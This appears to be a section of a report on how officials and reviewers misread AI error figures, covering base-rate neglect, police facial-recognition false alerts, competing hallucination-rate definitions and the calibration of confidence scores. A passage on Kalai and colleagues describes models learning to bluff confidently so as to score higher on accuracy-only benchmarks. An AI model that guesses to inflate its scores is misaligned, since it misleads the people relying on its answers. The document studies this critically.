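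The scoring counted only the direction of the change, so a student could score well without realising how far the value falls as a condition becomes rarer. The weak result for the false positive rate is unfortunate because that is the input an approver most needs to understand when the condition is rare.

Mikhaylova and colleagues argue that over-reliance on AI is a kind of base-rate neglect. They say a reviewer should combine the AI's suggestion with how likely the conclusion was beforehand, but people instead judge how good the evidence is and treat that as the probability that the conclusion is true. They also cite earlier research in which less reliable evidence made people lower their estimates without moving them towards the base rate. If that holds for AI, telling a caseworker that a tool makes many mistakes may lower their confidence in a flag without prompting them to ask how common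 fraud is. The argument is plausible, but it relies on similarities to other research because they had not yet tested it on people using an AI.

### Students of machine learning make the same mistake

Training in the technology doesn't reliably prevent the error. Mike and Hazzan rewrote the Casscells problem for people taking introductory courses in machine learning. In their version, an algorithm never misses a photo of a lion but labels 5% of photos of other animals as lions. It runs on a collection in which 1 photo in 1,000 shows a lion. Participants had to estimate the chance that a photo labelled as a lion actually showed one, choosing from six percentages between 2% and 95% or "not enough data".

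In the first phase, 61% of the 98 participants were wrong. The most common wrong answer was 95%, which 32% of all participants chose. In the second phase, a new group got the lion question and a matching one about diseased tomato bushes, which used counts such as "5 out of 100" instead of percentages. In this group, 50% solved the lion question and 58% the tomato one.

The multiple-choice format probably inflated these results. A participant who guessed had a 1 in 7 chance of being right, and seeing "about 2%" on the list may have made some people reconsider. Mike and Hazzan give the format as one possible reason their students did better than the Harvard doctors. The other is that the students knew more about probability, since more than half of those who got the lion question right justified their answer with Bayes' rule.

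The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The text gives 174 participants for the second phase, but the tables give 153, and the percentages match 153. The abstract says about a third of students failed, but the failure rate was at least 42% on every version of the question.

Participants' backgrounds made a bigger difference than the wording. In the first phase, 13 of 21 researchers in social science and digital humanities were right, compared with 20 of 51 undergraduates in computing and engineering and 5 of 26 high-school computer science teachers. The teachers did no better with counts in the second phase, when 8 of 34 were right. Within each group, the difference between the two wordings was small enough to be due to chance.

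These groups are too small to rank professions, but their results suggest that an organisation shouldn't assume its technical staff will read a flag correctly. Mike and Hazzan say that most of the social science and humanities researchers already knew Bayes' rule, which may have helped them more than a computing background would have.

### When the AI has learned the wrong base rate

An AI system can be trained on data with an unusual base rate. A symptom checker trained on records from a dengue outbreak, for example, may diagnose dengue too often in most clinics, where the disease is much rarer. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) tested how such a tool affects its users.

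Forty-six UK residents, recruited online, diagnosed fictitious patients with a common cold, influenza or dengue from ten symptoms that don't clearly point to any one of the three. Participants read that colds are the most prevalent human disease, influenza is common, and dengue is very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe. Each participant judged 60 patients with each of two AI tools, answering once alone and again after seeing the tool's advice.

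One tool was trained on equal numbers of cases of each of three diseases, and the other on cases that were about 90% dengue. The second tool was 95.0% accurate on its training data but 73.2% accurate on a separate test set in which the three diseases were about equally common. The first tool was 82.8% accurate on its training data and 81.9% accurate on the same test set. An approver who saw only the training figures would have picked the tool that did worse on the test set.

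Participants never saw these scores. The researchers chose patients so that each tool's advice was right exactly half the time. The tools therefore made the same number of mistakes, but of different kinds.

Participants' average relative AI reliance was 55% with the balanced tool and 12% with the dengue-heavy tool, while their relative self-reliance was 58% and 75%, respectively. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that participants noticed that the second tool tended to diagnose dengue and stopped following its advice, even when it was right.

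That can't be the whole explanation. A relative self-reliance of 75% means participants still gave up a right answer after wrong advice about 25% of the time, twice as often as they corrected a wrong answer after right advice. The dengue-heavy tool influenced participants less overall, but much of that influence was harmful.

Von Felten and colleagues measured base-rate neglect by counting how often participants chose each disease. Someone who properly weighed the stated prevalences would mostly choose colds and hardly ever choose dengue, while someone who ignored them would choose all three diseases about equally often. Before seeing any advice, participants chose dengue less often than colds but influenza about as often as colds. The researchers interpret this as little neglect between dengue and colds, and some between influenza and colds.

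Advice from the dengue-heavy tool made participants more likely to choose dengue. Over the 60 patients, the answers they gave before seeing each patient's advice also drifted towards dengue. With the balanced tool, they chose dengue and influenza less often as they went on. The researchers conclude that a biased AI can worsen a person's own neglect of base rates and that an unbiased one can reduce it.

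This measure has problems. The published estimates imply that about a quarter of first answers with the balanced tool were dengue, which seems like heavy neglect of prevalence for a disease with six local cases on the whole continent. But the patients didn't follow the stated prevalences either. With the balanced tool, the three diseases were about equally common, so a participant who chose strictly by prevalence would have misdiagnosed many patients. The data do show a drift towards dengue, but it could also be ordinary learning from a misleading adviser, or anchoring on the adviser's earlier answers, which von Felten and colleagues acknowledge as an alternative.

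The study had only 46 participants, and some of its results are better supported than others. The drop in relative AI reliance was very large, and the researchers had planned that test in advance. They changed the analysis of disease choices after seeing how the experiment went, and they describe those tests as exploratory. Their statistical model for those choices also seems to treat each participant's 240 answers as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The participants were lay people judging invented patients, so it is unclear whether doctors judging real patients would show the same drift.

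### False alarms in police face scans

Live facial recognition cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist and alert officers to a match. Most alerts in London are now correct, although one might expect mostly false alarms because hardly anyone who walks past is on the list.

The Metropolitan Police (the Met) scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and counted ten false alerts. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the force's false alert rate as 0.0003%. The local news site South West Londoner, using deployment records, gives a rate of 0.56% for 2025. The second figure is well over a thousand times the first, but they don't contradict each other because they measure different things. The Met divided false alerts by all the faces it scanned, while the news site's rate is the share of alerts that were false.

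The first figure is nearly the same as the false positive rate, because almost no one scanned was on the watchlist. The second is the share of alerts that were wrong, so the positive predictive value is about 99.4%. If ten false alerts were 0.56% of the total, there were roughly 1,800 alerts, though this is only an estimate because the two figures cover slightly different periods. About 1 in 1,700 people scanned therefore set off a correct alert, and about 1 in 300,000 set off a false one.

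A low base rate thus leads to mostly false alarms only when the false positive rate isn't much lower than the base rate. If the system had wrongly flagged 1 person in 1,000, a vendor could have advertised a specificity of 99.9%. But three million faces would have produced about 3,000 false alerts, and well over half of all alerts would have been wrong. The Met used to have a similar problem. In 2020, 87.5% of its alerts were false, according to South West Londoner's figures.

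A trial at London railway stations had a similar rate of false alerts per face but a very different result. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that British Transport Police spent about £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. That match was the only alert in six months, according to *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026), a summary of a Guardian story in the Russian newspaper Российская газета.

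At the Met's rates, half a million scans would produce one or two false alerts and about 300 correct ones. The stations' one false alert is therefore about what we should expect, but they produced no correct alerts. Either hardly anyone on the watchlist passed the cameras or the system missed those who did, and we can't tell which from the published counts. Fraser Sampson, an expert on biometrics and surveillance quoted in the newspaper, says that results depend on the location, the time of day, the watchlist and who is likely to be there. Most of these affect the base rate. A police force that bought the system because of the Met's 99.4% could therefore get no correct alerts, as the stations did.

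Police in Western Australia also divided their errors by the number of faces, which gives a more flattering figure than dividing by the number of alerts. They reported nine incorrect alerts from 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial, an error rate of 0.00065%, but a civil liberties group disputes how they calculated it, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026). The police also reported 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and 10 people found for welfare checks. If each of those 278 outcomes came from a separate correct alert, and there were no other correct alerts, then about 3% of alerts were wrong. This figure is rough because outcomes and alerts don't match exactly. At the Perth Royal Show, for example, 15 alerts led to three arrests and seven encounters with sex offenders. Still, an officer responding to an alert needs to know how likely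 it is to be wrong, and 3% is a much closer estimate of that than 0.00065%.

The positive predictive value also depends on what counts as a correct alert. The Met counts an alert as correct if the person is the one on the watchlist, but people can be on the list for reasons other than an outstanding arrest. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* points out that most people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. An official could therefore accurately quote a value of over 99% for "this person is on the list" or below 50% for "police want to arrest this person".

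An overall rate can also hide differences between groups. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force said that this was a very small sample and that no imbalance was statistically significant. Ten cases are few, but how surprising the result is depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were black. Chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time if half of them were black, and less than once in 2,000 times if a quarter were.

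The Met says that trained officers review every alert before acting and that none of its false alerts led to an arrest. A false alert can still harm the person stopped. South West Londoner reports that officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes and threatened him with arrest while demanding his fingerprints, although he had shown them several identity documents to prove that he wasn't the person on the watchlist.

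## What a hallucination rate counts

The Metropolitan Police's false alert rate for facial recognition is 0.0003% or 0.56%, depending on whether one divides the false alerts by the number of faces scanned or by the number of alerts. Hallucination rates for language models also depend on the denominator, but they are all called "hallucination rates". The same model could have a rate of 2% on one test and 88% on another.

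The simplest hallucination rate is the share of all answers that are false. The AI company Oumi checked Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, on 4,326 searches. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that the summaries were 85% accurate in October and 91% accurate in February, after Google upgraded the underlying model. If every inaccurate answer counts as a hallucination, the rate fell from 15% to 9%.

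Other tests give the model a document to summarise and count how often it adds something false. The company Vectara runs a well-known one on news articles. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, lists rates from 1.8% to 5.4% for the top 15 models. These tests compare the summary with the document, so a faithful summary of a mistaken article would still pass.

For longer texts, evaluators can split each answer into individual claims and count the share that are false. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* covers seven models on three sets of prompts, with rates from 0.8% to 37.7%. A low rate per claim can still mean most texts contain an error. If 2% of claims are false and the errors are independent, about 64% of texts with 50 claims will contain at least one false claim.

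The highest figures usually come from a measure that excludes every question the model got right. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a false answer instead of, say, admitting that it didn't know. Journalists and consultants quote this measure most often in the examples below, and they often get it wrong.

### What researchers mean by hallucination

Researchers also disagree about which errors are hallucinations. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles, drawn from five major AI conferences. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. In other work, the word can mean a departure from a source document, any false statement about the world, or a failure to follow instructions. Under some of these definitions, "I'm not sure, but maybe 1987" is a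 hallucination if the right year is 1988.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

The distinction can change the results a great deal. The researchers put factual questions to two small language models in many wordings. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the questions that a model had got wrong were ones it got wrong in every wording, without ever expressing doubt. When the researchers added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, that share fell to 4%, while the share that the model never got right but expressed doubt about at least once rose from 2% to 32%.

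Kim and colleagues don't count this second group as hallucinations, even when the model's original answer was confident and wrong. That makes sense for researchers who want to know whether a model can be prompted to express doubt. But a caseworker sees only one answer, and if it is confident and false, it doesn't help them that a differently worded prompt would have produced some doubt.

### How AA-Omniscience calculates its rate

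AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Only an expert would be likely to know the answers. Models can't search the web, and they are told to answer only if confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

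Another language model then sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. An answer of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, then

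$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The correct answers are missing from the second denominator. To find the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, we have to put them back. The share of questions it doesn't get right is one minus its accuracy, and the hallucination rate is the part of that share that it gets wrong, so

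$$\text{share of all questions answered wrongly} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{hallucination rate}$$

Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. The hallucination rate covers only the 46% of questions it didn't get right. The model answered 88% of those wrongly, which is about 40% of all questions (0.46 × 0.88). Few people would guess from "88%" that the model got more questions right than wrong.

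The rate can rise while wrong answers become rarer, because its denominator, the number of questions the model doesn't answer correctly, shrinks as the model learns more. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25. Its rate is 25 out of 50, or 50%. If its successor gets 80 right, gets 15 wrong and declines five, the rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Partial and declined answers count as zero.

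### Which model suits which use

Two invented models show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Per 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 30 |
| Wrong | 22 | 7 |
| Declined | 10 | 63 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 22% | 7% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions it answered | 24% | 19% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 69% | 10% |
| Net score | 46 | 23 |

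A reviewer looking at an answer needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. The models are fairly close on that measure, with 24% of Model A's answers false and 19% of Model B's. Model B makes fewer mistakes mainly because it answers fewer questions, so its hallucination rate of 10% makes it sound safer than it is.

Model A suits people who will check the answers anyway, such as researchers looking for leads. Model B may suit a public enquiry line where nobody checks the answers, as long as staff can handle the 63 questions it declines.

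An approver can make this more precise by deciding how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a declined question earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *k* points. Model A then scores 68 − 22*k* and Model B scores 30 − 7*k*. Model A scores higher until *k* reaches about 2.5, and Model B scores higher beyond that. Once *k* passes about 4.3, both scores are negative, and the office would do better using neither model unless someone checks the answers.

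Model A is realistic. At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 68%. Its net score was 46, so it answered about 22% of questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of about 69%.

Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If *A* is its accuracy, then *A* − 0.11(1 − *A*) = 0.54, so it got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. Compared with Fable 5.1, it gave about nine fewer right answers per 100 questions and 17 fewer wrong ones. On these figures, Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one.

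Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score wasn't among the top three, the lowest of which was 46, so it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly. An office that picked it for its low hallucination rate would therefore have got fewer right answers than from either of the other two models.

These scores aren't comparable with those from before October 2026. The new version has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower even though they haven't got worse.

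Even on the same questions, the hallucination rate can change much more than the share of questions answered wrongly. On the older set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate rose from 63.6% for Fable 5 to 72.6% for its successor, Fable 5.1. Accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%. By the formula above, the share of all questions answered wrongly went from 22.0% to 23.8%. The new model gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so its net score stayed the same while its hallucination rate rose by nine points.

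### Why models guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, argues that this scoring teaches models to bluff. It compares models to students taking an exam in which a wrong guess scores no worse than a blank.

Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and declines to answer the other 40. A second model answers the same 60 correctly, guesses on the rest, and gets four of those right. The second model scores higher on accuracy, 64 to 60, although it has made 36 false statements and the first has made none. Developers who train their models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess.

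Subtracting a point for each wrong answer reverses the ranking, with the model that declines scoring 60 and the guesser 28. A guess with probability *p* of being right now scores *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when *p* is above one half. With a penalty of three points, *p* would have to be above three quarters.

The first AA-Omniscience results fit this argument. GPT-5 had one of the two highest accuracies, 39%, and its hallucination rate of 81% means it answered about 49% of questions wrongly. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but answered only about 31% wrongly, so a buyer who ranked the two by accuracy would have picked the model that gave more wrong answers.

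Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalising models for admitting uncertainty. They don't think a few extra hallucination tests will solve the problem, because developers will still want high scores on the main ones. Their argument is largely theoretical, so it doesn't establish how much of the guessing comes from scoring rules and how much from other parts of training. But developers seem able to reduce guessing. Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was 88% in November 2025, and Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11% a year later, a far bigger drop than the change in questions is likely to explain.

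Rewarding caution can also give a high score to a model that answers nothing. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have a net score of zero, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 when the test began. Artificial Analysis also combines this test with others in an overall index, where accuracy now has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. A model that declined every question would therefore get a third of the points available for the test.

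### Published misreadings

*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, defined the hallucination rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers". It gave Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Under that definition, the model's correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142% of the questions, which is impossible. A later article in the newsletter, *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, used the right denominator and gave GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of about 86%.

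Those two numbers led to another mistake. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* put the model at "1.51 false-confident answers for every correct one", which is 86 divided by 57. But GPT-5.5 answered only about 37% of all questions wrongly, so the actual ratio is about 0.65, meaning the model was right more often than wrong.

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* described the rate as the share of false responses "among all incorrect attempts", which, taken literally, would always be 100%. The article also listed Claude 4.5 Haiku as knowledgeable but unreliable, while Jackson and colleagues had classified the model as less knowledgeable and more reliable.

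Even Artificial Analysis doesn't always describe its measure precisely. Its launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), left partial answers out of the denominator. In September 2026, the company wrote that Fable 5.1 had "attempted to respond" to 72.6% of the questions it didn't get right. The model had attempted 93.4% of all questions, so it attempted about 80% of those it didn't get right, and 72.6% is the share it answered incorrectly. These errors are small, but they make it harder for journalists to get the definition right.

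Probably the most widely repeated claim is that hallucination rates range "from 22% to 94%", which writers usually attribute to Stanford. The numbers are AA-Omniscience hallucination rates for 26 models, from Grok 4.20 Beta at 22% to gpt-oss-20B at 94%. They appear in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, but Stanford didn't run the test. MyBusinessFuture's *Stanford AI Index 2026* nevertheless told medium-sized companies that "Stanford benchmarked" the models.

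A manager could easily misread this range to mean that the best model makes up 22% of its answers and the worst nearly all of them. Two of the 26 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave about the same number of wrong answers, although their rates of 26% and 50% make Haiku look about twice as reliable. Haiku's accuracy was only 16%, so its 26% rate means it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Gemini's net score of 33 implies that it also answered about 22% wrongly, while getting about 55% right, more than three times Haiku's share.

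Stanford's chapter adds to the confusion by saying that a lower rate implies a model that is "more knowledgeable or better at knowing when it is unsure", although Haiku had a low rate and was much less knowledgeable than Gemini. The chapter does warn that AA-Omniscience and Vectara's summary test are not directly comparable. Without that warning, a reader might compare 1.8% with 94% and think both measure the same kind of failure.

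The chapter's list of highlights also conflates two tests. On Stanford HAI's website, which repeats the list, the 22% to 94% range appears under the heading "AI models struggle to tell the difference between knowledge and belief", beside results from KaBLE, a separate test of whether models can distinguish what someone knows from what they only believe. In KaBLE, the 2024 model GPT-4o was 98.2% accurate on true beliefs but 64.4% on false beliefs that the user expressed in the first person.

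Some readers have taken these figures for results of a single test. AI Accelerator Institute's *The age of AI evangelism is over* gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a "46% collapse rate" when users state false beliefs. In Stanford's chart, 46% is that model's AA-Omniscience hallucination rate, which does not involve users' beliefs. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, cite the range and then present GPT-4o's drop in accuracy as evidence that "these rates" are unstable. They then argue that companies need new systems for controlling AI, so the mix-up already appears in governance advice.

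Other writers have mistaken the test's conditions for those of ordinary use. A chart on the website Voronoi came with the claim that AA-Omniscience results show "what users encounter in real-world deployments". Many users ask easier questions and have web search tools, both of which should reduce errors. But few users tell the model to answer only if it is confident, so it may guess more often than it did in the test.

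These cases show that some people who write about AI for a living misread hallucination rates, but they don't show how common the mistake is among officials or managers. Researchers could measure that by showing officials and managers a published rate and asking how many of 100 answers they expect to be false.

### What users notice

People who use chatbots also form their own impression of how often the chatbots are wrong. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports an undated survey, which must be from 2025 or later because it treats DeepSeek's chatbot as one in common use. Among people who use AI to find facts, 23% said they encounter hallucinations very or fairly often, 33% said infrequently or rarely, and 17% said they had never noticed one. Among those who do so daily, 33% said very or fairly often and 11% said they had never noticed one.

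The survey measured only the errors people noticed. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar subject and doesn't check the answer may never find out that it was false. Oumi's figure for AI Overviews was 9% of answers wrong. At that rate, a person who asked one question a day would have roughly a 6% chance of getting through a month without a false answer. Easy questions would improve those odds, but many of the daily users who said "never" have probably believed something false. An approver who asks staff whether a tool makes things up has the same problem, because staff can report only the errors they caught.

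People who notice more errors tend to trust chatbots less. Among people who use AI to find facts, 21% of those who often encounter hallucinations rated chatbots at 6 or more out of 10 as a source of facts, compared with 35% of those who encounter them infrequently or never. Catching errors may have made people more sceptical, but sceptical people may also check more answers and so catch more errors. Daily users trusted chatbots more than others did, with 43% giving a 6 or higher, although they were also more likely to say they often encounter hallucinations.

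## How people read confidence scores and confident wording

Accuracy figures and hallucination rates describe a large set of answers. A confidence score is a number beside a single answer, such as "fraud, 90%". It appears to give the chance that this particular flag is right, which is what a reviewer needs, but whether it does depends on where the number comes from.

### Where a "90%" comes from

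A "90%" confidence score may be a model's raw output. A classifier, such as a fraud tool, scores each possible label, and the software displays the highest score as a percentage. The scores look like probabilities because they add up to 100%, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that 90 of every 100 outputs scored 90% are right. The scale can also mislead because, with only two labels, the higher score is always at least 50%, so "52%" is little better than a coin flip.

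Language models compute a probability for each fragment of text they might write next. Researchers can use these probabilities to measure a model's confidence, for example by checking the probability of the letter "C" as the answer to a multiple-choice question. Chatbot users seldom see these probabilities.

A "90%" is a calibrated probability if someone has checked the scores against known answers and found that about 90 of every 100 outputs with that score are right. The calibration holds only for cases similar to the ones checked. If a "95%" on the invented benefit tool's flags is accurate when half of all claims are fraudulent, the same score would be far too high in an office where fraud is rare.

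A language model can also write its own confidence score, such as "I'm 90% confident", which it generates like the rest of its text. The answer can depend on how someone asks. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) asked six language models how confident they were that code they had written for child-welfare risk prediction handled a particular modelling problem. In 331 cases, the model answered "N/A" when asked for a percentage but picked a confidence category for the same code when offered categories instead.

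*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared internal probabilities, written confidence scores and the wording of answers across 80 models, and it recommends wording as a practical signal of uncertainty. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against presenting confident language as a calibrated probability unless someone has validated it for the specific task. The two positions are compatible, but an overseer who sees "90%" on a screen usually can't tell whether anyone has done that validation.

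### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a tool marks 100 outputs "90%" and 70 of them are right. At that score, the tool is overconfident by 20 points. To measure calibration over a whole set of outputs, researchers usually sort them into bands by score and average the gaps, giving larger bands more weight:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \times \left| \text{average confidence}_b - \text{share right}_b \right|$$

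Here *N* is the number of outputs and *n_b* is the number in band *b*. If the tool marks another 100 outputs "60%" and 60 of them are right, the gap in that band is zero, and the overall calibration error is (0.5 × 0.20) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.10.

Discrimination is whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 0.5 if the scores carry no information and 1 if they separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

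A tool's confidence scores can be well calibrated without helping a reviewer tell right outputs from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. If a tool is right 70% of the time and marks every output "70%", its calibration is perfect, but its scores don't show a reviewer which outputs to check. If another tool marks all its right answers "95%" and all its wrong ones "90%", it is badly overconfident, but a reviewer who noticed the pattern could catch every mistake. An engineer could fix the second tool by relabelling its scores, but this wouldn't help the first, which gives every output the same score.

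Real systems fall somewhere in between, and *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* found that a well-calibrated score may still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model with a well-calibrated score gets 25% of its answers wrong. To bring that down to 5% by withholding low-scoring answers, it has to discard over half of its correct ones. If an office sent the low-scoring answers to staff instead, the staff would have to check about 60 of every 100 answers, and most of those they checked would be right.

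Sometimes a model's confidence score is almost useless for telling its right decisions from its wrong ones. In *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models reviewed another AI's restaurant recommendations, accepting or rejecting each one and rating their own confidence from 0 to 100. One of them, Qwen3-Next-80B, rejected correct recommendations 294 times with a mean confidence of 94.4, close to its mean of 94.9 when it accepted correct ones.

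Other models' scores were more informative on the same tasks. Gemma 3 27B's confidence averaged 75.6 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91.3 when it rightly accepted one. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 66.1 and 79.8. An office that sent low-confidence verdicts to a person would catch some of those two models' false alarms. With Qwen, no cut-off would help much, and the office might not realise this. It might likewise not notice that the review rule in Yorke's experiment flagged from 0.9% to 41.0% of outputs, depending on the set-up.

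### Why overconfidence is hard to notice

A reviewer who sees one case at a time can hardly detect poor calibration. A single wrong output marked "90%" is little evidence of it, because a well-calibrated tool gets one in ten such outputs wrong. The reviewer would need a record of many outputs with similar scores, and whether each was correct.

Suppose a caseworker learns whether each of ten outputs marked "90%" was correct, and the tool is right only 70% of the time at that score. There is a 38% chance that at least eight of the ten are correct, which would look normal. A smaller error is even harder to spot. If a tool marks its answers "80%" but is right 70% of the time, someone who checked 40 of them could easily see an accuracy anywhere from 55% to 85%. Real caseworkers have even less evidence, since the scores vary from case to case and many claims are never confirmed or disproved.

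Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice when an AI's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In their first experiment, 126 people chose which of three cities a photo showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

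| AI's average score | Participants who judged its calibration correctly | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 12 of 42 | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (well calibrated) | – | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 11 of 42 | 70% | 7.2 points |

Most people in the underconfident and overconfident groups thought the scores were about right, yet the scores strongly affected how often they followed the AI. Scores that were ten points too high or too low removed roughly 40% of the benefit of having the AI.

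In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on their practice tasks. About 75% of those with a miscalibrated AI now judged its calibration correctly. But their final answers weren't significantly better than in the first experiment, because they also became less willing to accept good advice.

With the underconfident AI, this reaction was backwards. People should follow an AI more if it is right more often than its scores suggest, but average trust in this AI's predictions was 4.4 among people who had this information and 5.0 among those who didn't. Participants may have taken "the scores are off" to mean "the AI is bad". The two experiments recruited separate groups, so this comparison is weaker than those within each experiment, but the effect on trust was similar for the overconfident AI.

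### When a score changes reliance but not the decision

Even a well-calibrated score may not lead to better decisions. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), 72 online workers used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions, and after each one they could switch to the AI's prediction. Some also saw the AI's confidence, written as a count out of ten. The researchers had checked that these scores matched how often the AI was right.

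Without confidence scores, participants relied on the AI about equally often whether it was confident or not. With scores, they relied on it considerably more when its confidence was above 80%. This happened even in groups that had to decide whether to hand over the prediction without seeing the AI's answer. The scores therefore improved reliance as designers hope, but did not detectably change the accuracy of the final predictions.

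Zhang and colleagues think this is because people and the AI found the same cases difficult. When the AI was very confident, participants had usually reached the same answer already, so there was little to correct. When it was unsure, their own answers were no better. Overriding an answer marked "60%" improves accuracy only if the reviewer would be right more than 60% of the time on such cases. Participants were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, and were right 65% of the time overall, compared with its 75%.

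The researchers also gave some participants a fact that the AI lacked, the person's marital status. It made little difference, but it was only a small advantage, since the AI was 83% accurate without it and 84% accurate with it. A radiologist who has examined the patient may have far more useful information that the AI lacks. With only nine people in each version, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement.

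A larger experiment seems to show a big benefit from calibrated confidence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that was right on half of them and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. They called an answer "calibrated" if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and "miscalibrated" if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

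This result is easy to misread because calibration describes many outputs together. A well-calibrated tool is still wrong on one in ten of the answers it marks "90%", and Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. On their calibrated puzzles, the label in effect revealed whether the AI was right. The 20-point difference is therefore closer to the benefit of a score that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, which no real score does. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the difference could come from the puzzles themselves, because everyone saw the same advice and label on each puzzle.

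The experiment does show how much people rely on the confidence label. When participants were wrong and the AI was right, they mostly switched to the AI's answer if its confidence was labelled "high" and mostly kept their own if it was labelled "low". Their ratings of the advice's usefulness also depended more on the AI's confidence than on whether that confidence was justified.

A confident AI can also make people surer of their own decisions. In an experiment with about 200 participants, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people's average confidence in their decisions was about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The effect is small, and it is reasonable if the AI's certainty is informative. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations raised people's confidence without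 making them more accurate. People who were surer of their first answer were also less likely to accept a conflicting AI answer, with about 42% lower odds for each extra point of confidence.

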